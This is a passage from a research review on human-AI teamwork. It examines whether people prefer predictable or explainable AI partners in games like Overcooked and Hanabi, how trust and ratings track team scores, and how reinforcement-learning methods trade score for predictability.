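3. Each branch ends in a set of probabilities for actions such as "get an onion". Training penalizes spreading the probability over many actions, which makes the agent easier to predict.
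4. After training, a program removes branches that the agent can never reach and questions that an earlier branch has already settled.

The finished decision trees had only two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other, and their agents scored lower than an ordinary neural network trained by fictitious co-play (FCP). With their simulated training partners, the tree averaged 315 points and the network 403 in Forced Coordination. In Optional Collaboration, a new kitchen where mixed-ingredient soups earn more, they averaged 171 and 295. Two copies of a hand-written program that passed ingredients across the counter scored 408 there, so the low scores come from the difficulty of training a good tree, not from readable rules as such.

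Fifty people then played four rounds in each kitchen, with ten people in each of these conditions:

- They could view and edit the agent's tree between rounds.
- The agent retrained itself between rounds using the person's recent play, and they could view the new tree.
- They could view a tree that never changed.
- They played with the same unchanging tree but couldn't see it.
- They played with the FCP network.

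Seeing the tree did not directly improve the score compared with playing with it unseen. This may be because a tree with two or three endings contains little that a player couldn't pick up by watching. People also saw it only between rounds, while the Minecraft tree was on screen during play.

In Optional Collaboration, people who could edit the tree scored higher than those who could only view it, and FCP's remaining lead over the editors was not significant. In Forced Coordination, FCP did significantly better than all four tree conditions, though several people who edited their trees beat the best FCP team in the last two rounds. People who already knew decision trees improved more in Optional Collaboration, and opinions of the editing screen varied widely, so being able to read a policy doesn't mean everyone can improve it.

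People mostly rated the higher-scoring agents better. In Optional Collaboration, they trusted the FCP network more than the hidden tree and thought it contributed more. They also rated the editable tree as more fluent to work with than the hidden one. Paleja and colleagues found no significant difference in ratings between the editable tree and FCP, even though FCP scored higher. Being able to understand and change a partner may make up for some lost points. But with ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and editing gave players control as well as understanding.

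### An agent that announces its next step

An agent can explain itself more simply by announcing what it is about to do. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tried this in Overcooked's Counter Circuit. One part of their learned agent picks a subtask, such as "place onion in pot", and the other carries out the movements. The agent announced its chosen subtask in a sentence like "I'm going to…" when the human was in the way, when it began an important step, when it had walked a certain distance or when it changed subtasks, with at least six seconds between messages.

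Thirty-eight people played four 80-second games each. Fourteen had a silent partner, fourteen read the partner's explanations as text, and ten heard them in a synthetic voice. Scores averaged 125 points without explanations and 114 with them, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136).

People with explanations improved somewhat faster, by 9.3 points per game compared with 4.6 (p = 0.087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may speed up learning about the partner. But estimated from those slopes and the average scores, people with explanations rose from about 100 to 128 points, and those without rose from about 118 to 132. The people with explanations were catching up after a worse start, which could also mean that the messages were distracting at first.

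The clearest effect was on people's bond with the partner, which averaged 4.65 on a seven-point scale for the silent agent, 4.26 for the one with text and 3.23 for the one with a voice (p = 0.003). Trust did not differ, though the two-item trust scale was unreliable.

Fernandes and Sardinha think the spoken messages led people to expect the agent to do what it said. The agent chooses its subtask again at every time step, so it could announce one plan and switch to another a moment later. One participant, who received the messages as text, noticed that it "kept saying it was going to do A and then did B or C". Such messages accurately report the agent's current choice but don't reliably predict its next move.

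This account is plausible, but the reported results don't include how often the agent failed to do what it said it would, or whether the people who noticed had the weaker bond. The voice may have been irritating. The text was easy to miss, and one player noticed it only in the last game. The study therefore shows only that written explanations had no effect large enough to detect, not that they are harmless.

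### What should a partner explain, and when?

Another participant objected that the agent could only guess what they wanted, and that they couldn't tell it to do something else. Partners built on language models could in principle fix this. *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes an Overcooked partner that keeps its plan as a network of subtasks and expands or trims it as it communicates with the human. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a language model writes one decision tree for inferring what the partner is doing and another for choosing the agent's own action. A second step turns both into a Python program. If the conversion is faithful, the agent follows the same trees that a person can read, which should prevent the kind of mismatch Fernandes and Sardinha's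 participants noticed.

These are designs, though, and the experiments with simpler agents suggest that people may not benefit from them. The Minecraft tree improved people's predictions when they only had to watch, but it didn't help novices build faster.

Explaining before or after the task might avoid the distraction. In *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), the robot summarizes a joint strategy for the person before they start, using key moments and a short written description. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) proposes that the team review its play afterwards. It compares this review to the training that human teammates need before they understand each other. Human Hanabi players already do something similar.

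The partner also doesn't need to explain everything. In *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, Leahy and Siu (2024) recommend telling people in advance about behavior that will violate their expectations, and explaining the reason. For example, a robot searching an area might go wherever it is most likely to learn something. Its path can look wasteful because people expect others to move efficiently toward a goal. Designers could change the path, but if it is the best one, they should tell the user about it beforehand instead of making the user get used to it.

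To find such cases, Leahy and Siu suggest a table that lists common human expectations on one side and the robot's functions on the other. For a Hanabi agent, one entry might be that people expect a partner to play a newly drawn card after a hint. The advice is sensible, but they base it on earlier psychology and leave testing the method to future work. The method also works only for surprises that designers can foresee and justify. If an expert were told that the agent sometimes discards playable cards, the discards would be less surprising but would not be better moves.

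### When more trust makes a team worse

A higher trust rating may not be a success, although studies often treat it as one. In the game with the AI assistant Marvin, accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Before the update, Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted its answers would average 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object, the same as one who never accepted them. Players could earn money only by learning which answers to accept, so raising or lowering their trust in all answers alike would gain nothing.

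The same applies to explanations. The Minecraft agent followed the same policy with and without its tree, so any trust the tree added was an improvement only if people had trusted the agent too little before. If their trust had already been about right, any increase made it too high.

Too little trust is also a problem, because a person who gives up on a partner loses its good advice. In the first Hanabi experiment, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, self-described experts were more likely to give up on the learned agent, Other-Play. Siu worries that the same will happen with real systems whose users are often experts, such as a missile defense assistant for people with 25 years of experience. But the Hanabi experts weren't necessarily wrong to distrust Other-Play. To judge whether they trusted it too little, researchers would need to know how often its hints were worth acting on and how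 often people acted on them.

Most of these studies can't show whether people relied on their AI teammates, because they measured trust only by what people said. Siu and colleagues, both studies led by Paleja, and Fernandes and Sardinha all used questionnaires, and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* used a survey after each game. Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024), in *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, had 156 people respond to scenarios in which an AI teammate explained its actions, which is even further from relying on one.

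The missile game is an exception because it recorded both trust ratings and how long people took over from the agent. With the accurate agents, the two measures were consistent. Marvin's players showed their reliance each time they accepted an answer. Coins recorded a real choice of partner, but a person can choose a partner for its good intentions and still check everything it does.

### Which links in the causal chain have researchers tested?

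A common assumption is that predictable behavior helps people understand a partner, that understanding leads to trust, and that trust leads to preference. Attig and colleagues, for example, expected people to rate their learned Hanabi agent as less cooperative because its behavior would be less transparent and predictable. People did rate it lower, but the agent was also a poor partner, which could explain the ratings.

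| Proposed link | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable behavior leads to understanding | Missile game with regular or random errors | People found regular errors more predictable only when the agent was accurate |
| Explanations lead to understanding | Minecraft, first experiment | Both kinds helped people understand decisions, and the tree improved their predictions |
| Understanding leads to trust | Minecraft, second experiment | More trust in one group of 15 people |
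| Understanding leads to trust | Overcooked agent that announced its subtasks | No significant difference |
| Trust leads to preference | None of these experiments changed trust separately | Untested |
| Goodwill leads to preference | Coins | Warmth predicted preference beyond points |

The link between explanations and understanding has the best support, because people had to answer factual questions instead of rating their own understanding. However, Paleja and colleagues measured understanding in one Minecraft experiment and trust in another, so they can't show that the people who understood the agent better also trusted it more.

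Liking a partner, perhaps just because the team scored well, may also lead people to rate it as trustworthy and easy to understand. In Coins, people preferred an erratic selfish partner to a steady one, so what a partner does to people can affect their preference independently of how predictable it is.

Even if the whole chain is real, its effect may be small. Suppose an increase of one standard deviation at each step raises the next by half a standard deviation, and predictability affects preference only through this chain. Making a partner one standard deviation more predictable would then raise preference by only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125 standard deviations. That would fit the very small effect on enjoyment in McDonald and Gonzalez's experiment.

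## How well do people's ratings track what the team achieves?

People's opinions of a partner can relate to the team's results in three ways:

- They can follow the score, as in most of the Overcooked studies, where players favored the partner with which they delivered the most soup.
- They can differ even though scores don't differ significantly, as when people preferred SmartBot to Other-Play in Hanabi.
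- They can run against the results, so that people choose a partner with which teams score less.

Only the last pattern could show that people accept a lower score to get something else they want in a partner. Even then, their reason may be unrelated to predictability.

Winning may improve people's opinions of an AI teammate. In a small chess study, *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 club players each teamed up with Maia, a chess program trained to predict human moves. On each turn, one partner named a type of piece and the other chose the move, and the human player decided who did which. Everyone had the same Maia, set to play like an intermediate club player. The 13 players who won their game gave higher average ratings than the eight who lost or drew. Trust, for example, averaged 3.36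 out of 6 among winners and 2.44 among the others.

Of the four ratings, only team cohesion differed significantly (p = 0.025), and that difference would not remain significant after a standard correction for running four tests. Winners may also have given higher ratings partly because Maia helped them more. Maia's strength was fixed at a chess rating of 1500, but each opponent was matched to the player, and the players ranged from 400 to 2200. Maia was therefore far stronger than the weakest players' opponents and far weaker than the strongest players' opponents.

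### The top scorer that few people chose

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people's opinions of their AI teammates conflicted with the team's results. In their game, a person and an agent collect points by intercepting targets that move across a circular area. All five agents were rule-based. One, called Ignorant, maximized its own points as if it were playing alone. The others took the person into account, for example by avoiding targets the person was already chasing or working in a different part of the area.

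Participants played one round with each of two agents and then chose the one they preferred. With at most five targets on the screen, teams with the agent Ignorant had the highest average score, but people chose it in only 20% of its pairings. They chose Omit, one of the more considerate agents, in 65% of its pairings, and its teams' average score was almost as high as Ignorant's.

Predictability doesn't seem to explain people's preferences, since their ratings of the statement "I understood the bot's intentions" did not differ between agents. When targets were scarce, people were less likely to choose an agent that had often taken targets they were already pursuing. The popular agents responded to what the person was doing, which suggests that people prefer a partner that responds to them in some way over one that ignores them.

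Mayer and colleagues modeled the choice between agents X and Y as

log(P(X)/P(Y)) = β₀ + β₁(X₁ − Y₁) + β₂(X₂ − Y₂) + …,

where each bracket is the difference between the two agents on one measure, such as the points the person earned. Neither the person's points nor the agent's clearly predicted the choice, but the gap between them did. People preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own. The model can't fully separate these measures, though. Whenever the agent is ahead, the gap is simply the agent's points minus the person's, so a dislike of inequality looks much like a wish to score more oneself.

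### What does a correlation of 0.2 mean?

In the larger Hanabi follow-up, the correlation between team score and teamwork rating was 0.20. Squaring it gives 0.04, which means a straight-line prediction of one from the other accounts for 4% of the variation.

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.20 with team score. A team that scores one standard deviation higher then has a predicted rating 0.2 × 10 = 2 points higher. The predictions have a variance of 2² = 4, which is 4% of the ratings' variance of 100. Among people with the same score, ratings would still have a standard deviation of √96, or about 9.8 points. If both measures follow a bell curve and we pick two players at random, the one with the higher score gives the higher rating only about 56% of the time.

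A low correlation doesn't show that people hardly care about results, because imprecise measurement also lowers it. The usual formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of rating),

where reliability is the share of a measure's variation that isn't noise. If, for example, the reliabilities were 0.5 for the score and 0.7 for the rating, an observed correlation of 0.20 would imply a true one of about 0.34. The partner's real quality would then account for about 11% of the variation in people's underlying opinions. That is still a small share, but almost three times as large.

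### Other reasons for a gap

Players often judge a partner after only a few short games. Suppose teams average one point more per game with partner A than with partner B, and single-game scores have a standard deviation of 5. After three games with each partner, the difference between a player's two averages has a standard deviation of 5 × √(2/3), or about 4.1, so about 40% of players will have scored higher with B. If all players prefer the partner they scored higher with, that 40% will choose B without knowing that teams score less with it on average. With 30 games each, the figure falls to about 22%. Researchers should therefore compare each person's choice with that person's own scores as well as with the average for each agent.

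One bad mistake can also outweigh many good moves in a player's memory. In the chess study, one participant said they completely changed their approach because of an early move that "lost me my knight", and from then on tried to limit what Maia could do. A partner that plays well but occasionally blunders could get worse ratings than a steady one with the same average score. Researchers could mistake this difference in ratings for a preference for predictability.

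The order in which people play with their partners also matters. Varying the order balances the effect of practice across the group, but each player still has less practice when they meet their first partner than their second. People also compare the second partner with the first, so an ordinary teammate may seem excellent after one who ignores every hint. Researchers can check for this by analyzing only the ratings of each person's first partner, though this discards half the data.

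The scores shown on screen may also affect people's opinions. Mayer and colleagues displayed separate scores for the person, the agent and the team, which made it easy to see who was contributing more. People might have minded Ignorant less if they had seen only the team's total. Players in the Coins experiment saw no running score.

Payment can be too weak to make people care about the score. When only the top scorer wins a prize, as in the first Hanabi experiment, most players can choose the more pleasant partner without losing any money.

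Finally, a questionnaire that combines several ideas into one score can hide what people are reacting to. When there were few targets, Mayer and colleagues' participants thought Ignorant was about as competent as two of the agents they liked better. A single "teamwork" score would not have shown that they could recognize a good player and still not want to play with it.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

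People can also be wrong about the results themselves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools.

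Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a time saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%.

The trial is relevant because a person who says "we did better with this partner" may be mistaken, though it didn't measure how much developers liked the tools, and an AI coding tool isn't a teammate in a game. Someone who chooses the worse partner because of this mistake has misjudged the score rather than knowingly accepted a lower one. A visible score in a game largely prevents the mistake. A software project has no running total, and the developers never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way.

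The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also put people off. The developers who turned down paid work to avoid working without AI may have done so because AI made them faster, because they enjoyed using it, or both.

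Self-reported gains from AI have become much larger. In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of the work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. These figures can differ from the speed figure because people may use AI for quick tasks that aren't very important. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and actual gains, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Current tools could well produce large gains, but the survey can't establish their size.

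### Do people dislike tools that make them think?

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) studied overreliance, measured as how often people follow an AI's suggestion when it is wrong. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

In the simple designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation right away. The "cognitive forcing" designs were meant to make people think for themselves. Participants had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. These are the averages:

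| Measure | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 3.72 (not significant) |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 3.62 (not significant) |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.95 |

People found the forcing designs more complex, but their trust in the system and desire to use it did not differ significantly between designs. These group averages only weakly support the common claim that people dislike the designs that help them most, or Buçinca's statement in the *Communications of the ACM* article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* that participants disliked the forcing designs. Correlations within the data are better evidence, because people who trusted or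 liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. That could simply mean that trusting people check less, whichever design they use.

The forcing designs also didn't improve overall results, so participants who preferred the simple designs weren't choosing worse results overall. A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and the averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the simple designs and about 67% with the forcing designs. Participants also had little money at stake, since only the top performer in each of three batches won a $3 bonus, an average of about 3.5 cents for each of the 260 people recruited.

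Later studies partly confirm that such designs reduce overreliance. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) asked some students to reflect briefly between consulting ChatGPT and giving a final answer. Those students accepted 39.7% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 62.4% among students who weren't asked to reflect. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* also found less overreliance when people received only part of an explanation. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI advice in an experiment on psychiatric risk decisions with 373 participants.

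Less overreliance doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, because people may also reject good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment with 400 people, three ways of presenting a language model's advice reduced overreliance but generally didn't help people rely on it appropriately. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found that delaying advice or giving it only on request didn't significantly improve overall performance.

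The claim that people dislike the more effective designs has less support. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some identified the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. People who looked for assumptions overlooked fewer errors than those who considered changes (p = 0.008), but neither group differed significantly from people who did neither exercise. According to the abstract, users found the less effective exercise more helpful, but the results section reports no significant difference in how helpful they found the two.

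The ranking of the exercises is uncertain. People who looked for assumptions were more accurate than those with no exercise before Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, but less accurate afterward (odds ratio 0.45).

Lower trust ratings can also be more accurate. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people trusted the AI less after answering reflective questions it had generated (p = 0.032), possibly because the questions drew attention to errors in its reasoning. If those errors were real, the lower trust was more accurate.

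### Ratings, free choices and paid choices

Rating scales are good for separating opinions about different traits, such as competence and fun. But people give up nothing by rating a partner highly, and one person's 5 may be another's 6. Asking people to choose between two partners avoids this difference in scale use, because each person compares the partners directly. However, the choice shows only which partner someone prefers, not how strongly.

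People's explanations of their choices can be misleading too. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants often mentioned quality and personalization, but neither predicted which emails they wanted AI help with. Likewise, a player who says they chose a partner for its predictability may be giving a reason that sounds sensible but didn't drive the choice.

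A study can show that people would give up points only if they choose between partners whose expected scores they know, and the choice affects their pay. The players in McKee and colleagues' study made a choice with real consequences, but they chose between one agent and playing alone. METR surveyed workers on what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the question was hypothetical and employers receive much of the benefit. METR suggests repeating the question with a real chance that respondents lose access.

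### How to measure the price of predictability

A trade-off experiment in Overcooked could work like this:

1. The researchers build two partners that only bring onions, one with a fixed route and pot and one that varies them. A first group of players establishes the average team score with each.
2. New participants play ten rounds with each partner, in random order, and see the team score after every round. Now and then the game pauses and they guess the partner's next move, which shows whether they really find one partner easier to predict.
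3. Participants choose a partner for another ten rounds under several different terms. The researchers deduct 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 soups per round from the score with the predictable partner. The screen shows what earlier players averaged with each partner after the deduction, and every remaining soup earns 10 cents.
4. The computer picks one of these choices at random, and the participant plays on those terms. Any answer could count, so participants have a reason to answer each one honestly.

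The deduction isn't necessarily the real cost. If teams deliver one soup more per round with the predictable partner, a deduction of one soup only makes the two equal. The researchers should therefore use the net cost c, the number of soups a player can expect to lose by choosing the predictable partner. They can then fit

log(P(predictable)/P(varied)) = a − bc,

where a measures the preference at equal scores and b how strongly people respond to the cost. The two partners are equally popular when c = a/b, which is the price at which the typical player switches.

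With invented values of a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, 69% of people would choose the predictable partner at equal scores, 57% if it scored one soup fewer per round, and 45% if it scored two fewer. People would be evenly split at a gap of 1.6 soups per round. A gap near zero would mean that predictability matters at most as a tie-breaker. A clearly positive gap would support the strong form of the claim, and designers would know how much score they could give up for predictability before most people chose the adaptive partner.

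Some participants will accept a large deduction because they misread the screen or don't care about a few cents. To detect this, the researchers could offer another group two partners that behave identically but wear different hats. The price in that group should be about zero. They should also estimate prices separately for experienced players, since experts seemed to care more about a partner's habits in the first Hanabi experiment. With a deduction, participants don't have to watch the partner play badly. A second version could use a predictable partner that really does deliver less, so that the price includes any annoyance at its poor play.

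*Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) estimates a similar exchange rate between enjoyment and accuracy in imaginary workplaces. Participants acted as managers and assigned tasks to a person or an AI, knowing how accurate each would be and how much the person would enjoy the work. In the first experiment, with 200 participants, about 3.5 points of enjoyment made up for one point of accuracy.

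A second experiment, with 600 other participants, varied the importance of the task. The exchange rate rose from 2.96 points of enjoyment per point of accuracy at low stakes to 4.03 at medium stakes and 6.11 at high stakes. The decisions were hypothetical and concerned someone else's enjoyment, but the results are a good reason to run the Overcooked experiment at more than one rate of pay. If players would give up 1.6 soups at 10 cents each but almost none at a dollar each, the lower-paid result would be weak evidence of which partner people want when mistakes are expensive.

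## Can an agent be trained to be predictable, and what does it cost in score?

Developers can train an agent to behave more regularly, to play more like a person, or to show its intentions early. In several experiments this lowered the score only slightly or even raised it, although strong pressure toward regular behavior cut the reward by more than half in two simulated tasks. There is much less evidence about how people respond to these agents. Many of the agents have run only in simulations, and studies that did pair them with people mostly recorded scores or movements, not opinions.

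The methods differ in whose expectations they take into account. Suppose an agent chooses action a with probability p(a), and its partner expects that action with probability q(a). The partner's average surprise, in bits, is

−Σ p(a) log₂ q(a) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the agent's choice in that situation. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the partner's expectations are from what the agent does. Making an agent less random lowers H(p) but may leave D(p‖q) unchanged or increase it.

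For example, suppose people in some situation choose move A 10% of the time and move B 90% of the time. An agent that always plays A has zero entropy, but it surprises a partner who expects human play by 3.3 bits every time. An agent that copies the human mix has an entropy of 0.47 bits and surprises the same partner by 0.47 bits on average, so it is more predictable to that partner even though it plays more randomly.

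| Training method | What it adds to the ordinary reward | What becomes easier to predict, and for whom |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | A penalty for irregular behavior | The next state or action, for a network trained on this agent |
| Closeness to human play | A penalty for moves that people rarely make | The next move, for someone who expects typical human play |
| Legibility | A reward for actions that point to one goal | The goal, for an observer who reasons as the designers assume |
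| Avoiding apparent blunders | A penalty for moves that look clearly bad, or a ban on them | Which moves the agent won't make, for anyone who knows the game |

### Penalizing irregular behavior

Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, propose a method called Predictability-Aware RL. The agent learns to maximize

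E[Σ γᵗRₜ] − k·h,

where the first term is the usual expected reward, h is the entropy rate of the agent's trajectory, and k sets how much reward the agent should give up for a lower entropy rate.

The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next state, given the states so far. A robot that turns left or right with equal probability at every junction has an entropy rate of 1 bit per junction. If it turns left 90% of the time, the rate is 0.47 bits, and if it always turns left, the rate is zero.

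The agent has to estimate this quantity while it learns:

1. It acts, and the program stores each state, the action taken and the state that followed.
2. A network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. The network's error serves as the measure of uncertainty. If the errors follow a bell curve, the entropy rises with the logarithm of the average squared error.
4. Training then favors actions that earn reward and lead to situations where the network's errors are small.

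The researchers tested the method on simulated walking robots. Each figure below is an average over ten trained agents with 50 runs each. A lower entropy rate means more predictable movement. The rate can be negative for continuous quantities such as joint angles.

| Weight k | Walker: reward | Walker: entropy rate | Ant: reward | Ant: entropy rate | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: entropy rate |
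|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 3,145 | 0.74 | 3,014 | 0.52 | 5,192 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 3,414 | −0.16 | 3,185 | 0.27 | 5,116 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 2,279 | −0.20 | 2,634 | −0.41 | 5,342 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 1,794 | −1.51 | 1,612 | −4.77 | 5,687 | −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1,212 | −1.98 | 1,218 | −6.44 | 4,463 | −0.97 |

At the smallest weight on predictability, agents lost little or no reward. Rewards varied so much between runs, with standard deviations mostly above 1,000, that the small gains and losses at this weight mean little. At the largest weight, Walker and Ant lost about 60% of their reward, and HalfCheetah lost 14%. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe the rewards as near-optimal, depending on k, but this is accurate only for the small weights.

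The Ant results suggest that a strong penalty can make a robot very predictable but useless. At k = 0.5, the robots' runs lasted longer than under ordinary training, but their reward per step fell from about 3.7 to 1.2. In the standard version of this task, a robot earns 1 point per step just for staying upright, so these robots were probably hardly moving.

In a highway simulation, agents with the penalty slowed down and stopped overtaking, which most people would call more predictable driving. At k = 1, their total reward rose from 18.9 to 20.9 because they drove for longer before the run ended, but their reward per step fell from about 0.77 to 0.71. In a roundabout, however, the agents kept up a constant high speed, which other drivers might not find reassuring. They did this to get through as fast as possible, because the roundabout was the main source of complexity.

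### Regular behavior that a person couldn't guess

A network can learn regularities that a person would miss. Suppose a chef in Overcooked takes its onion to the top pot when the number of time steps left is even and to the bottom pot when it is odd. A network given the clock can predict every trip, but the choice of pot looks random to a person who doesn't spot the rule.

The method also trains on a different quantity from the one in the formula. The network in step 2 receives the agent's action as an input, so it only has to predict the consequences. Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that if every action has a fixed result, the uncertainty in the network's predictions is zero however erratically the agent chooses. They prove that a deterministic policy that minimizes this substitute also minimizes the true entropy rate, so the substitution is mathematically sound for agents that don't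 randomize. But a teammate doesn't know the action in advance, and predicting it is usually harder than predicting its consequences.

In a team, the penalty might teach an agent to stay away from its human partner, who is the main unpredictable moving object in a shared kitchen. In one of the paper's tests, a robot had to cross a room with moving obstacles and could switch them off, which reduced its reward from 1 to 0.95. Robots trained with the penalty learned to use the switch. The experiments had no human partners, so it is speculation that an agent would avoid one, but a developer who used the method for teamwork would need to check for it.

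You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, penalize irregular actions instead of uncertain states. Their agent's reward at each step is

r\* = r + α log q(aₜ | zₜ, zₜ₊₁, aₜ₋₁),

where r is the ordinary reward, z is a compressed description of the state, and q is the probability that a second network gives to the agent's action. If there were only a few possible actions and the network gave the chosen one a probability of 0.9, the agent would lose about 0.1α. At a probability of 0.1 it would lose 2.3α. Repetitive actions are easier for the network, so the agent develops a steadier rhythm.

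This method didn't lower scores. Over 20 training runs per task, it averaged more than an ordinary algorithm called SAC on all six simulated movement tasks, though the gain was under 4% on two of them. On the task with a walking humanoid, it averaged 479 and SAC averaged 317. Two earlier methods for producing simple behavior scored only 53 and 1 with the same humanoid, so how much simplicity lowers the score depends a good deal on how a method enforces it.

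The favorable scores come from very light penalties, though, with α set to 0.0001 for one task and 0.00001 for the others. You and colleagues measured regularity by compressing recordings of the robots' movements with an ordinary file-compression program, since repetitive movements make smaller files. On the Walker task, raising α from 0.0001 to 0.001 shrank the files by 2%, and raising it to 0.01 halved them. They don't report the scores at those two higher settings, so we don't know how a large gain in regularity would affect the score.

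Walking is also an unusually good case for this kind of training because a steady gait is both regular and efficient, whereas a cook has to respond to whatever their partner just did. The second network is given the state that followed each action, zₜ₊₁, when it predicts that action, so its task is closer to working out what a chef must have done than to predicting what it will do next. You et al. leave interaction with people to future work, so neither of these low-entropy methods has been tested to see whether people find the agents predictable.

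### Staying close to human play

A developer can instead penalize the agent for departing from what people do. Let τ(a) be the probability that a person would choose action a, and Q(a) the expected score after it. The policy π that maximizes

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λD(π‖τ)

is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

A method called piKL uses this formula. The larger λ is, the more the agent keeps to human play instead of pursuing a higher score.

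Suppose that move A from the earlier example is worth 10 points and move B is worth 9. At λ = 1, the relative weights are 0.1 × e¹⁰ for A and 0.9 × e⁹ for B. Dividing both by e⁹ leaves 0.272 and 0.9, so the agent plays A with probability 0.272/1.172, or about 23%. At λ = 0.2, the one-point advantage counts five times as much in the exponent, and the agent plays A about 94% of the time.

| Policy | Chance of the better move | Expected value | Surprise to a partner who expects human play |
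|---|---|---|---|
| Copy people exactly | 10% | 9.10 | 0.47 bits |
| λ = 1 | 23% | 9.23 | 0.89 bits |
| λ = 0.2 | 94% | 9.94 | 3.14 bits |
| Always choose the better move | 100% | 10.00 | 3.32 bits |

In this example, people rarely choose the better move, so an agent can't score much higher without becoming more surprising. If people chose A 90% of the time, an agent that followed them would lose only 0.1 points. How much an agent loses by playing like a human therefore depends on how well humans play in the situations that matter.

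*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied the idea to Hanabi in an agent called piKL3:

1. The researchers trained a network to imitate people, using about 240,000 games from the website Board Game Arena. They then generated 250,000 new games by adding search, with λ ranging from about 1 to 10, and trained a network on them that could imitate players of different strengths.
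2. They trained a new agent as a partner for that network. During this training, the agent preferred the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ = 0.1.
3. During real games, the agent also searched ahead before each move. The search stayed close to the policy from step 2 unless another move looked much better, which was meant to prevent disasters in unfamiliar situations.

The λ in step 2 is small, so it mostly breaks ties. If people choose one move nine times as often as another, the agent chooses the less popular move only if it is worth at least about 0.22 points more (0.1 × ln 9). The researchers included this term because an agent trained with an imitation of a person can learn odd moves that help the imitation but would confuse a real player.

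In simulated games between two copies of the network from step 1, raising λ from 1 to 10 pulled the players much closer to ordinary human moves and lowered the average score only from 22.66 to 21.81. Plain imitation averaged 19.72.

The researchers then recruited 56 people, who each played one game with piKL3, one with a human expert, and one with an agent trained without the human penalty as a partner for a plain imitation network. A team that lost all its lives scored 0.

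| Who played | With a human expert | With the agent without the penalty | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 people | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| The 14 who called themselves experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The two agents' scores did not differ significantly. In a further test, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the agents, and averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the other agent (p = 0.097). Staying closer to human play did not visibly lower scores with real partners and may have raised them. The researchers couldn't collect enough games to test the three steps separately, so the experiments don't show which one was responsible.

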